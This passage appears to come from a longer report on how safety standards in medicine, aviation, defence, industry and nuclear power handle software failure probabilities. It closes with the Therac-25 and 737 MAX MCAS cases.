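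In both calculations, the limiter reduces the number of injuries by a factor of 10,000. An engineer can therefore compare external safeguards without knowing how often the software fails. A limiter that fails on 1 demand in 1,000 allows ten times as many injuries as one that fails on 1 in 10,000, whether the software fails every day or once a decade. The assumption is much less useful for judging whether the pump is safe enough overall, because that depends on the software's actual failure rate.

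The comparison also depends on the limiter being able to stop the failure. One of the Ivenix faults caused a pump to continue at the old rate after a secondary infusion had finished. A limiter that acts only above the maximum safe rate would not stop this, because the old rate might be normal. For that fault, the manufacturer cannot use the figure of 1 in 10,000 and needs another safeguard, such as a device that cuts off the flow after a set volume. The figure may also be too optimistic if it covers only wear, since errors in designing or fitting the limiter could also make it fail.

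P2 can still be estimated, because the assumption concerns only the software. Doctors may know how large an overdose a patient can tolerate, and nurses may know how quickly they would notice one. If better monitoring reduced P2 from 0.1 to 0.02, the probability of injury with the limiter would fall from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 500,000. These estimates can also be poor, but there is often some evidence about the people and drugs involved.

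The rule in IEC 62304 is mainly a way to decide how rigorous development should be. According to an annex to the 2007 edition of ISO 14971, a more rigorous process tends to introduce fewer systematic faults and miss fewer of them, so the required rigour should increase with the severity of the possible harm and decrease if there are good safeguards outside the device. This is plausible, but the standards give no estimate of how much the extra work helps. A class C label therefore shows that the developers had to take more care, but it sets no upper limit on how often the software fails.

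The rule also gives manufacturers a useful incentive to put protection outside the software, since a good hardware limiter can spare them much of the work that class C requires. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, relied on software for protection that hardware had provided in earlier models.

The incentive is weaker now that other software can serve as the external safeguard. Team-NB considers a control system with a separate protective system that also contains software. Under the 2006 rules, both were in class C. Under the amendment, the protective system could lower the control system's class, but only if the manufacturer gives the protective software a failure probability below one. The manufacturer would need evidence for that number, and failure was assumed because such evidence is hard to get. Knight and Leveson's experiment is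 another reason for caution, because the separately written programs in it failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

Health care procedures pose a similar problem. A second nurse may catch most wrong doses on a quiet ward but far fewer during an emergency, and the manufacturer has little control over how well the check works in either case. A company that lowers its software's class because of such a check is relying on a probability that is also uncertain.

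Manufacturers that assume a failure probability of one don't have to revise it when the code changes. In 2005 the FDA believed that most software problems in the field occurred in devices whose software had changed since the agency's review. A failure rate measured on the reviewed version would have been a poor guide to those devices.

The corresponding disadvantage is that a good track record does not lower the software's safety class. The IEC amendment has special rules for legacy software, meaning software already on the market without enough evidence that its developers followed the current standard. The manufacturer must review reports of incidents and near misses, identify which documents required by the standard are missing, and decide which of those would reduce the risk enough to be worth producing. At a minimum, it needs records of system tests. But it must work from a safety class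 assigned in the usual way, so ten years without a failure do not lower the assumed probability.

### Objections to the rule

Critics mostly object to using the assumption for the whole risk analysis. The Johner Institute gives the example of a standalone program that displays a patient's medication. If the program is assumed certain to fail, it would show the wrong medication almost every time. Doctors would notice some of the errors, and some patients would not be harmed, but the institute estimates that the probability of harm would still be between 1% and nearly 100%. The program has no hardware that could be fitted with a limiter, so the risk would usually be unacceptable, and hardly anyone could sell such software.

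As an invented example, suppose doctors overlook 1 wrong medication in 5, and 1 in 10 of those seriously harms the patient. With the software's failure probability assumed to be 1, the probability of serious harm is 1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, or 1 in 50 uses. This result comes almost entirely from that assumption, so we learn very little about the program from it.

The institute also argues that a single passed test disproves a failure probability of 100%. This is correct if the figure means that the software fails on every use. But it could also mean that the software will fail at some point on one of the many devices that run it, which is often realistic. Suppose a fault appears once in 10 million infusions and hospitals use the pump for 50 million infusions over its lifetime. The fault will then appear five times on average, and the probability that it appears at least once is 1 − e^(−5), or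 99.3%, which no practical amount of testing would contradict.

Georg Heidenreich, who took part in the standards committee's discussions, told the institute that "this 100% assumption is used for the safety classification only" and not for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. On this reading, putting the medication program in class C means more work for its developers but does not prevent its sale. The manufacturer then estimates the risk separately and can use a more realistic failure probability.

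There is good evidence that the committee intended this. The 2006 rule was in the clause on classification. The Team-NB document, which Heidenreich helped to draft and the committee's experts reviewed, says that the safety class is independent of probability, but that probability and severity together determine whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Still, auditors who applied the rule more widely had some excuse, because the FDA's 2005 guidance did apply the assumption to the estimate of risk.

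Restricting the rule to classification answers the objection about standalone software, but the manufacturer still needs a failure probability to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Johner Institute suggests that new software should fail no more than once in 100 uses if its developers follow good practice and their tests run nearly all the relevant code. For software that has proved itself in service, it suggests a figure at least ten times lower.

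Its evidence for these figures is indirect. For example, it cites a study of Java projects in which tests that ran 80% of a program's statements found about 70% of the faults researchers had planted. The study measured how well tests find faults, not how often the remaining faults cause failures. But a claim of 1 failure in 100 uses is modest enough to test. By the 3/n rule, supporting it takes about 300 representative uses without a failure, and supporting a claim of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000.

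With the invented numbers above, a failure rate of 1 in 100 reduces the probability of serious harm from 1 in 50 to 1 in 5,000. A rate of 1 in 1,000 reduces it to 1 in 50,000, which would only just meet the limit in the pump example. So with the institute's estimates, some standalone software can meet its risk limit, but a new program that could seriously injure someone might not. Such a program would probably also need an external safeguard, perhaps a pharmacist who checks each prescription.

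### The rules in force

The 2019 edition of ISO 14971 does not require a probability for every risk. If a manufacturer cannot estimate the probability of harm from a hazardous situation, it must list the possible consequences and use that list to evaluate and control the risk. Under advice in the 2007 edition, the manufacturer could accept such a risk without assigning a probability if the harm would be minor. If the harm could be severe, it should use a reasonable worst-case probability, which it could set to one where convenient.

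The FDA's 2023 guidance takes a similar approach, which is less absolute than the agency's 2005 position. It warns that unrealistically low probabilities can lead manufacturers to choose the wrong safeguards, much as Ashmore's example of a failure rate of 1 in 10^31 directs attention to the wrong part. It suggests that manufacturers sometimes do better to identify dangerous failures than to estimate their likelihood. Under the guidance, manufacturers should set the probability of the software failure to one where a worst-case value is appropriate.

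This advice appears in a footnote on estimating risks, not in the part of the guidance on documentation levels. A manufacturer that sells in the United States may therefore still encounter the assumption in its main risk analysis, even though the IEC confined it to classification. But the FDA does not rule out a lower probability if the manufacturer can support one.

Choosing between Basic and Enhanced documentation also still requires some judgement about likelihood. The FDA says it included the word "probable" to exclude purely hypothetical risks, but it gives no numerical threshold for separating these from real ones.

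IEC 62304 still applies in its amended form. In April 2026 the German standards body DIN issued a correction to that version, *Medical device software* (2026). An earlier attempt at a second edition failed, and the record for CENELEC's *Health software* (2021), the European version of that draft, lists the project as dropped. In Jama Software's webinar summary, *IEC 62304 Edition 2*, Kaestner explains that the main parties could not agree.

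Forecasts of when the new attempt will be published range from 2027 to 2029. Critical Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2 changes* has the text entering its final-draft stage in May 2026 and appearing in early to mid-2027. This is almost certainly wrong, because ISS's *Health software*, the Serbian standards institute's entry for the IEC project, lists only a committee draft for that month, a much earlier stage. In July 2026 the Johner Institute reported that the working group had had to deal with nearly 1,500 comments and was about to issue a second committee draft. The IEC forecast publication in October 2028, but the Johner Institute thought 2029 more realistic. The text was still a draft in October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026).

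The new edition would replace the three classes with two levels of rigour. According to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025), Level I roughly corresponds to class A, and Level II to classes B and C. IntuitionLabs reports that software would qualify for Level I only if an early risk analysis of the whole product found that the software could not contribute to a hazardous situation. Software that acts as a safeguard would always be in Level II.

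If this test remains, the pump's software will probably be in Level II even with the limiter, because it could still contribute to an over-delivery when the limiter fails. The manufacturer would not need even an assumed probability to choose the level, but adding the limiter would no longer earn the software a lower classification. Members of the German committee are discussing whether manufacturers could bring back something like classes B and C within Level II by describing them in their development plans. Manufacturers could then keep their existing procedures and still comply with the new edition.

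## Severity ranking and worst-case analysis in aviation, defence and nuclear power

Engineers who build aircraft, weapons, chemical plants and nuclear reactors cannot estimate the probability that their software will fail, for the same reasons that makers of infusion pumps cannot. Under IEC 62304, the medical software standard, manufacturers assume the software will fail when they assign its safety class. Other industries use different substitutes for the missing probability, and some still assign probabilities to everything except the software.

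### Software levels in aviation

An airliner as a whole has numerical safety targets. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, grades system failures by severity and gives a highest acceptable probability for each grade. Software has a level instead, under DO-178C, the aviation industry's guidance on developing airborne software. The level determines how many objectives the developers must meet, such as reviewing the requirements and tracing them through to code and tests. The table sets the FAA's targets beside the levels, with the numbers of objectives that Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, gives for the previous edition, DO-178B. (DO-178C has slightly different totals.)

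| Severity | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A | 66 |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million | B | 65 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 57 |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D | 28 |
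| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | E | 0 |

To find the level, engineers list the aircraft's functions and ask what would happen if each one stopped, went wrong or acted when it should not. They can do this without knowing how the code works. The FAA gives the example of a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change of wind that can bring down an aircraft near the ground. Although the software may be complex, its failures result in false alerts, misleading information or the loss of the warning. Engineers grade the severity of each, and the worst grade determines the level.

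Rushby explains where the figure of one in a billion could have come from. Suppose 100 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, about 10 million hours in total, and each has 10 systems with 10 potentially catastrophic failure conditions apiece. If none of these 100 conditions is to occur in the life of the fleet, each can have a probability of at most about one in a billion per hour. The figure has stayed the same although some recent types number in the thousands. If 5,000 aircraft each flew the same hours and all 100 conditions just met the target, there would be about 50 catastrophic failures. Airliners have far fewer than that, so most conditions must be well inside the limit or much rarer than engineers can show.

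For a design to be acceptable, engineers must assume that any single component can fail on any flight, "regardless of its probability", and show that the result would not be catastrophic. The FAA allows some exceptions. Engineers can set aside a failure that any experienced person would agree could not realistically happen, though they may not use a probability calculation to argue this. They also need not assume that a single failure coincides with extremely rare operating or weather conditions. This exception depends on probability, but only that of the conditions.

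### Why the code has no failure rate

Suppose two computers can each keep an aircraft under control, and the hardware of each fails once in 100,000 flight hours. If these failures are independent, both computers fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, which easily meets the target of once in a billion. But both computers run the same code, and the calculation does not include software faults. A fault that stopped both computers once in 10 million hours would make the true failure rate 100 times the target without changing the calculated rate.

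The FAA distinguishes failures from errors. A failure occurs when a component no longer works as intended. An error is a mistake in the requirements, design or code, and it may cause failures. Engineers calculate probabilities for failures. For errors in complex systems, they rely on development assurance, the FAA's term for planned reviews, analyses and tests that become more demanding as the possible consequences become more severe. The FAA takes this approach because complex systems have too many states for anyone to test or even identify them all.

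DO-178C also states that the likelihood of a software error "cannot be quantified in the same way as for random hardware failures", in a passage quoted in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020). It covers software reliability models under "Alternative Methods", along with exhaustive input testing and service history, according to the contents list in the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014). A developer could therefore propose a failure rate, but the normal route to approval does not require one.

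Designers must still deal with a fault that stops both computers. The FAA counts multiple failures as one unless engineers can show that they are independent, and it asks engineers to consider errors that could affect several channels at once. One solution is to use computers with different software, as Airbus does in its fly-by-wire aircraft. Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests that this helps, but that nobody can calculate in advance how much.

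The FAA also does without probabilities for pilot error and evacuation equipment. It does not consider pilots' errors feasible to quantify, so the analysis can assume that pilots respond correctly to a warning if it is easy to recognise and the response does not overload the crew. This reverses the probability-one convention by assuming that the unquantified part of the system works. The FAA exempts evacuation equipment from the probability targets because evacuations vary too much to define suitable scenarios, and requires particular design features instead.

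### Whether more checking means fewer failures

In DO-178B, level A has only one more objective than level B and requires people outside the development team to do more of the checks, yet the failures it covers must be 100 times rarer. Rushby calls this a conundrum. The objectives concern whether the code is correct, and it is unclear how more evidence of correctness would produce a particular failure rate.

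Rushby's answer uses the probability that a program is perfect, meaning it will never fail dangerously however long it runs. As an invented example, suppose that 1 in 100 programs developed to level B has a dangerous fault, compared with 1 in 1,000 at level A, and that a program with such a fault fails dangerously once in a million hours. If we don't know whether a program has a fault, the probability that it fails dangerously in a given hour is 0.01 × 0.000001, or 1 in 100 million, at level B and 1 in a billion at level A. The extra work at level A makes a program more likely to be perfect but doesn't change how often a faulty one fails.

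This makes the scheme coherent, but nobody has measured what proportion of level A programs are perfect. Perfection also requires more than correctness, because a program can meet its written requirements and still be dangerous if those requirements are wrong. According to Rushby, most software errors arise this way. DO-178B concentrates on whether the code meets the requirements, so engineers have to find dangerous requirements mainly through the safety analysis of the whole aircraft.

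The best evidence for the scheme is the safety record. Rushby wrote in 2011 that nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error, though this was before the two 737 MAX crashes. But the record does not show how much the objectives contributed. Rushby also credits thorough accident investigations, experienced manufacturers, close oversight and the slow pace of change in aircraft design. A company in a younger industry could adopt the same objectives without any of these advantages.

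It is also hard to tell which objectives matter, because DO-178B does not state the purpose of most of them. At level A, developers must write tests from the requirements and show that these tests exercise the code's branches very thoroughly. Rushby points out that, besides its obvious purpose of testing the code well, this rule forces developers to write detailed requirements and exposes code that no requirement calls for. A new technique that tested the code equally well might provide neither of these other benefits. An FAA report has since set out the argument that DO-178C leaves implicit.

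### Control instead of probability in defence

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, is the American military's standard for managing hazards. (The current version, according to GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), dates from September 2023.) For most hazards, engineers combine one of four grades of severity with a level of probability. The standard makes an exception for software because the failure probability of a single function is "difficult at best" to determine and "cannot be based on historical data". Engineers instead combine severity with how much control the software has over dangerous equipment:

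- **Autonomous:** the software controls the equipment, and nothing can reliably intervene in time to prevent an accident.
- **Semi-autonomous:** the software controls the equipment but leaves time for an independent safeguard to act, or it displays a warning to which an operator must respond immediately.
- **Redundant fault tolerant:** someone or something else must complete the software's commands, and there are several independent safeguards against each hazardous condition.
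- **Influential:** the software supplies information for decisions, but the operator does not have to act on it to avoid an accident.
- **No safety impact:** the software neither controls dangerous equipment nor supplies information that matters to safety.

The combination gives a criticality index from 1 to 5, where 1 requires the most work.

| Software's control | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
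|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, the developers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. At index 2 they can omit the code analysis, and at index 3 they can also omit the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety testing, and index 5 requires no further safety analysis or testing.

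For example, software might steer an uncrewed navy boat around other vessels. A collision could kill someone, which is enough to make the severity catastrophic. If nothing can stop the boat in time when the software steers badly, the software is autonomous and has an index of 1. Adding an independent system that detects an approaching collision and cuts the engines would make the software semi-autonomous, but the index would still be 1. To reach 2, the designers would have to provide several independent safeguards and prevent the software from completing a manoeuvre on its own, perhaps by having a remote operator confirm each change of course. Software that only showed traffic to a helmsman who also kept a lookout would have an index of 3.

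A single backup therefore counts for less here than in the medical standard, where a hardware limiter could move a pump's software from class C to class A. Designers have to reduce what the software can do, and for a catastrophic hazard they must analyse the software unless it has no effect on safety.

The standard also says that if the tasks for index 1 are incomplete, the software's contribution to risk must be recorded as high. The programme manager must then either pay for the tasks or prepare a formal case for accepting a high risk. The default is serious at index 2, medium at index 3 and low at index 4. Missing evidence is therefore treated as a source of risk, and a named person is responsible for the decision to go ahead without it.

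The matrix resembles the one for hardware risks, but the standard says explicitly that the software matrix does not assess risk. An index of 1 means that the software could do great harm with little to stop it, so the developers should look hard for faults. Two programs that do the same job get the same index, even if one is badly written. An appendix offers a way to assign a risk level, but only to problems that the analysis has uncovered.

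*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) recommends building AI risk assessments on this standard because it considers the whole system. Hardware safety techniques are designed to find parts that break at random, so they are poor at finding design faults. But one of Khlaaf's examples, a language model that produces biased text, still gives the hazard a likelihood of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. The military standard replaced likelihood with degree of control for software because such figures are so hard to support.

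### Safety integrity levels in industry

IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related control systems, does attach a failure rate to each of its levels. An engineer first decides how reliable a safety function must be, such as opening a relief valve when a chemical reactor overheats. The function then has a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4:

| Level | Failures per demand, for functions that act when needed | Failures per hour, for functions that run continuously |
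|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Below 1 in 10 | Below 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | Below 1 in 100 | Below 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | Below 1 in 1,000 | Below 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | Below 1 in 10,000 | Below 1 in 100 million |

The software that carries out the function inherits its level, as does any other code that the engineers cannot clearly separate from it. This gives them a reason to keep safety functions small. But as Ladkin and Littlewood point out, nobody has to show that the software achieves the corresponding failure rate. The standard recommends development methods for each level, with stronger recommendations at higher levels. Software that commands a valve can therefore qualify for SIL 3 on the evidence of how its developers worked, even though the valve itself has to meet the SIL 3 failure rate.

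Ladkin and Littlewood object that a reliability target for the whole function implies one for its software. They believe that knowing how a program works inside is rarely if ever enough to establish that it meets such a target. They know of very few cases in which engineers have demonstrated the required reliability to assessors, though they think this should be routine. The underlying problem is that no body of evidence shows that moving from SIL 2 methods to SIL 3 methods makes software fail a tenth as often, even though the levels are a factor of ten apart.

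Defenders of the standard can reply that the methods are meant to prevent and remove faults, and that the level only determines how much effort to spend. They can also argue that demonstrating the rates is often impossible. A continuous function at SIL 4 would need 300 million failure-free hours, or about 34,000 years, for 95% confidence. This reply is good for continuous functions but much weaker for functions that act on demand, where even SIL 4 needs no larger a test than the one at Sizewell B, and SIL 2 needs only about 300 demands. Relying on methods alone is hard to justify where engineers can simulate the demands realistically.

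The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, has its own version of these levels. Lohn describes how engineers grade the severity of an injury, how often a car is in a situation where the failure would matter, and how easily the driver could keep control. The standard thus includes a probability, but it is the probability of the driving situation, which traffic data can help to estimate, and not that of the software failure. Only the worst grade on all three scales leads to the highest level, D. An airbag that inflates unexpectedly is at level D, while the loss of both rear lights is at level A, the lowest. (The letters run in the opposite direction from those in aviation.)

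Engineers can also meet level D with two components at level B if the two are sufficiently independent. This lets them build a very reliable function from less reliable parts, but such independence is difficult to show for software. Lohn aligns the levels of several industries by approximate failure rate to give AI designers a rough idea of what critical systems require, but concedes that treating the levels simply as tolerable failure rates oversimplifies the standards.

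### Assuming that every copy fails in a nuclear plant

A nuclear reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down when a measurement such as pressure or temperature goes outside its limits. It typically has four separate channels, and any two can trigger a shutdown. This protects well against worn-out parts, since three channels would have to fail before the system missed a real emergency. But if all four run the same software, one fault can disable them together, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

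In 1993 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted a policy for software failures that needs no estimate of their probability. For each accident in the plant's safety analysis, from a burst pipe to a loss of the water supply that cools the reactor, the plant's designers assume that a common-cause failure has disabled the digital protection system. They must then show that something else would keep the consequences within set limits.

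The backup for the protection computers must be diverse, meaning different enough that the same fault is unlikely to disable both. It might be a hard-wired circuit, a computer of another design or an operator with enough time to act. The control room must also have displays and manual controls that do not depend on the protection computers.

The analysis uses pessimistic assumptions about the software but more lenient ones about everything else. Safety analyses for reactors normally combine pessimistic assumptions about temperatures, flows and equipment. The NRC allowed designers to use realistic values in this analysis because it considered a common-cause software failure during an accident very unlikely. It also allowed a backup of lower grade than the protection system, provided its quality is good enough. The policy therefore still depends on a judgement about probability, although nobody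 has to write down a number.

The worst case is also not always obvious. Software can be dangerous because it does nothing during an accident, or it could start one by opening a valve at the wrong moment. A worst-case analysis covers only the kinds of failure its designers thought to include. Because a design must cope with every accident on the list, however rare, the policy can require an expensive backup for a combination of events that would almost never happen. The backup also needs maintenance and can act when it should not.

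### Putting software into a probabilistic risk assessment

Nuclear engineers also take the opposite approach. Lohn notes that the industry relies on probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often a plant would have a serious accident. Analysts start with an event such as a loss of power, trace which safety systems would have to fail before the reactor core was damaged, and combine the probabilities. When a digital system replaces an analogue one, they need a probability that its software will fail.

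Analysts who can't estimate how often software fails can assume that it always fails or leave it out, but both choices can distort the overall risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reactor needs an emergency shutdown once a year and that the backup fails 1 time in 100. If the analysts assume that the protection software always fails, they calculate core damage once in 100 years. That is 100 times the benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per year that US regulators use, and it would make any digital system look unacceptable. If they leave software out and count only hardware failures, at 1 in 100,000 demands, they calculate core damage once in 10 million years. Including a software failure probability of 1 in 10,000 would make it roughly once in a million years, so leaving software out would miss about nine tenths of the risk.

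In 2009 Brookhaven National Laboratory held a workshop for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission on whether software failures belong in probabilistic risk assessments. The experts agreed that software can have a failure probability, despite the objection that it is deterministic, because nobody knows when the conditions that trigger a failure will arise. They concluded that analysts could include software failure rates in their models, but did not settle how to estimate them.

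Brookhaven later developed such estimates, partly with the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute. One of its methods was a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of linked quantities in which evidence about one changes the probabilities of the others. Experts judge how well the developers did each stage of the work, from writing the requirements to testing. The network converts these judgements, together with the program's size and complexity, into a probability distribution for the number of remaining faults. Combining this distribution with the probability that a fault causes a failure gives a failure probability per demand.

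Test results can then refine the estimate. Suppose the network gives an average failure probability of 1 in 5,000, and the analysts represent their uncertainty with a standard distribution that carries the same weight as 5,000 demands. After 10,000 successful and realistic tests, the average falls to 1 in 15,000. A third of the weight behind that figure still comes from the network, much of which is based on expert judgement about how the quality of the work relates to remaining faults. The model still needs those judgements, but it makes each one explicit, so a critic can challenge it and see how much the answer changes. For a system with very few recorded failures, there is also little data to check the final figure against.

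European regulators accept failure probabilities for software but distrust very small ones. In a common position on safety-critical software, regulators from Britain and several other countries advise extreme caution about any claim that a single software-based system fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands. An IEC standard for nuclear plants suggests about the same limit, even for software developed to the highest criteria. This is close to the lowest probability that engineers can support with a large but feasible test, so a claim of a lower one would have to rest mostly on judgement.

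Under this limit, engineers cannot rely on a single computer system if protection against a frequent accident must fail on no more than 1 demand in 10 million. They might combine a system rated at 1 failure in 10,000 demands with a different one rated at 1 in 1,000, but they would then need good evidence that the two do not share a weakness. During the British assessment of the EPR, the reactor design for Hinkley Point C, the designers added a safety system that uses no computers.

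The NRC has moved some way towards using probabilities. In 2023 its commissioners approved an expanded policy that lets applicants use risk assessment to argue for less than a fully diverse backup. Analysts can do this without estimating how often the software fails. They set the probability of the common-cause failure to one and calculate how much the estimated frequency of core damage rises.

Suppose a pipe breaks once in 100,000 years, and the only backup to the software is an operator who fails 1 time in 20. If the software is assumed to fail every time, this accident adds one case of core damage in 2 million years. Under US guidance, an increase of less than one in a million per year is very small, so if the total from all accidents stays below that, a diverse automatic system may be unnecessary. For an emergency shutdown that is needed once a year, the same assumption and the same operator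 would give a 1 in 20 chance of core damage every year, and the designers would need a better backup. The probability-one convention works well here because the other numbers are available and it can only overstate the software's contribution to the risk.

### Looking for unsafe commands

Nancy Leveson, who ran the experiment with John Knight on independently written programs, has argued that the search for failure probabilities misses many of the accidents that software causes, because in these accidents every component does what its specification requires. One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which was lost in 1999. Investigators concluded that the software probably interpreted a jolt from the unfolding legs as a landing and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. The sensors and the software both worked as designed, so a failure rate for either would not have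 revealed the problem.

Leveson's alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which assigns no probabilities. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous situations that could lead to them. They then draw the system as a set of controllers, the commands each one gives and the information it gets back. For every command, they ask when it would be dangerous:

- not to give it;
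- to give it;
- to give it too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- to stop it too soon or continue it too long.

Finally, the analysts look for ways each unsafe command could arise and write requirements to prevent them. For an infusion pump, one unsafe command is to keep pumping after the patient has had the full dose. The Ivenix pump did this when a fault made it return to a finished infusion and continue at the old rate. Analysts would not have needed to imagine the exact timing that triggered the fault to write a requirement that the pump stop after delivering the programmed volume.

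This makes STPA useful early in a project, when there is no code to test and the design is cheap to change. It also includes operators and managers as controllers, so it can reveal dangerous human instructions as readily as dangerous code. However, the analysis can produce a long list of scenarios without indicating which are likely. Analysts can rank them by the severity of the loss, but a team with a limited budget still has to choose between scenarios that could all kill someone. If the diagram omits a controller or feedback path, the list will also be incomplete, and the method may not expose the gap.

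STPA can be used alongside the other methods. The Electric Power Research Institute, a research organisation funded by the electricity industry, has combined it with fault trees, which are diagrams that trace combinations of failures. Analysts use STPA to find unsafe commands that a search for broken parts would miss, then use the fault tree to see how much other protection stands between each command and an accident.

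### What the schemes have in common

All of these schemes require engineers to draw a boundary around the system and describe how people will use it. The FAA's analysis covers approved flying conditions and foreseeable events such as lightning and bird strikes, but its definition of external events excludes sabotage. When a military programme connects old software to a larger group of systems, MIL-STD-882E calls for reassessing how much control the software has, because a display that is harmless in one system may supply a critical input to another. Rushby expected growing interaction between aircraft systems to make certification harder for a similar reason.

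Engineers also need a reasonably complete list of what can go wrong inside that boundary. They have to know what each function does and how bad its loss or misuse would be, but they do not have to foresee every fault in the code, since thousands of different faults could lead to the same loss of windshear warning. Aviation and nuclear engineers have built their lists over decades of similar designs and careful accident investigation.

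When software fails, safety usually depends on a backup that does not share the fault, such as a second kind of flight computer, a hard-wired shutdown circuit or an operator who has time to act. Severity ranking and worst-case analysis can show where a backup is necessary, but they cannot make it independent of the system it backs up. The FAA's list of things that can make two channels fail together includes a shared sensor, a lost power supply, a local fire and a mistake in the requirements. If an engineer overlooks one of these, the backup may fail along with the main system.

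## What accidents, recalls and AI incidents show about assigned numbers

Once a system is in service, investigators can compare its failures with the probabilities and severity grades engineers had assigned. In two well-known cases, a radiotherapy machine and an airliner, the assigned values were badly wrong. Most field records are harder to interpret because they list failures without counting the uses in which nothing failed.

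### The Therac-25 fault tree

The Therac-25 could treat patients with either electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times stronger than electron treatment, and a filter to even out and weaken the X-rays. If the strong beam came on without the filter, the patient would receive a massive overdose. Earlier machines had hardware to prevent this, but the Therac-25 replaced much of it with software checks.

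The Therac-25's manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), used a fault tree to analyze the machine's safety in March 1983. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that AECL gave the event "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 1 in 100 billion and "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 in a billion. Leveson and Turner found no justification for either number.

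The analysis also left out software mistakes. AECL assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and it excluded any that remained. It counted computer errors only if they were caused by faulty hardware or by random disturbances such as electromagnetic noise. The numbers may have been reasonable for those causes, but a patient is in the same danger whatever makes the computer select the wrong mode.

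Between June 1985 and January 1987, there were six known cases of massive overdose among the 11 machines in use. A generous estimate of 30 treatments a day on each machine, 250 days a year for four years, gives 330,000 treatments in all. If the computer had selected the wrong mode in 4 out of every billion treatments, about 0.001 such errors would be expected in that time, and 0.13 even with 100 times as many treatments. A rough guess at usage is therefore enough to refute the 4-in-a-billion figure, whereas confirming it would have taken 750 million treatments without an error.

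AECL had far less evidence than that. Its quality assurance manager told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, then clarified that this meant 2,700 hours of use. Even if nothing had gone wrong in that time, the 3/n rule would support an upper limit no lower than about 1 failure per 900 hours.

AECL remained confident in the machine after the first accidents. A hospital physicist in Marietta, Georgia, later estimated that the first patient had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, compared with a normal dose of about 200. When he asked AECL whether the machine could have failed to spread the beam, its engineers said this was impossible. AECL gave a hospital in Yakima, Washington, a similar answer in February 1986. It is unclear how much the fault tree contributed to this confidence, but the tree gave the engineers no reason to suspect the software.

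After the second overdose, in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL suspected a faulty switch and redesigned the mechanism that reported the position of the turntable holding the filter. It claimed this improved the hazard rate "by at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000, while admitting that it could not be sure of the cause. AECL modified the Yakima machine in September 1985, and the machine overdosed a patient that December. Leveson and Turner think a software error probably caused the Hamilton overdose too, in which case the redesign did little to address the cause.

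AECL repeated the safety analysis after the accidents. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, reports that the new analysis gave every software event a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 per hour, based on the machine's history. Leveson and Turner object that using one figure for every kind of software error is like giving every fault in a car the same failure rate. But they consider other parts of the analysis reasonably conservative. For example, if software started a problem, AECL did not assume that other software would limit it.

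The new analysis was also more useful because AECL hired a consultant to inspect the code instead of relying on the number alone. The consultant found no errors in the part that selected the beam energy but could not be confident that it was reliable. AECL therefore added hardware that would prevent an overdose even if the software chose the wrong energy, an event to which AECL had once assigned a probability of 1 in 100 billion.

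### The severity grade behind the 737 MAX crashes

The Therac-25 accidents were unusual in involving coding errors. Mistakes in the requirements are a more common cause, according to Leveson and Turner. Such mistakes were the main problem with MCAS, a flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX that pushed the nose down when the aircraft seemed about to stall. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the wing's angle to the airflow, so one false reading could trigger it.

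That happened on Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. It happened again on an Ethiopian Airlines flight that crashed in March 2019, killing all 157 on board.

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it should not. Its engineers rated the effect in normal flight as Major, two grades below Catastrophic, according to Indonesia's accident investigators, the KNKT, as quoted by AirInsight. Boeing therefore did not have to analyse the failure as rigorously as a more severe rating would have required.

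The rating depended on how quickly pilots would react. Boeing assumed that they would recognise the failure within one second and respond within three more, according to ThePrint. The KNKT found that Boeing's engineers had therefore considered only three seconds of MCAS activity, the Anchorage Daily News (2019) reports. In that time MCAS could move the horizontal tail by 0.81 degrees, about a third of its full 2.5-degree movement. The engineers had not considered repeated activation. Because of the Major rating, Boeing did not test the full movement or repeated activation in a simulator, according to AirlineRatings.

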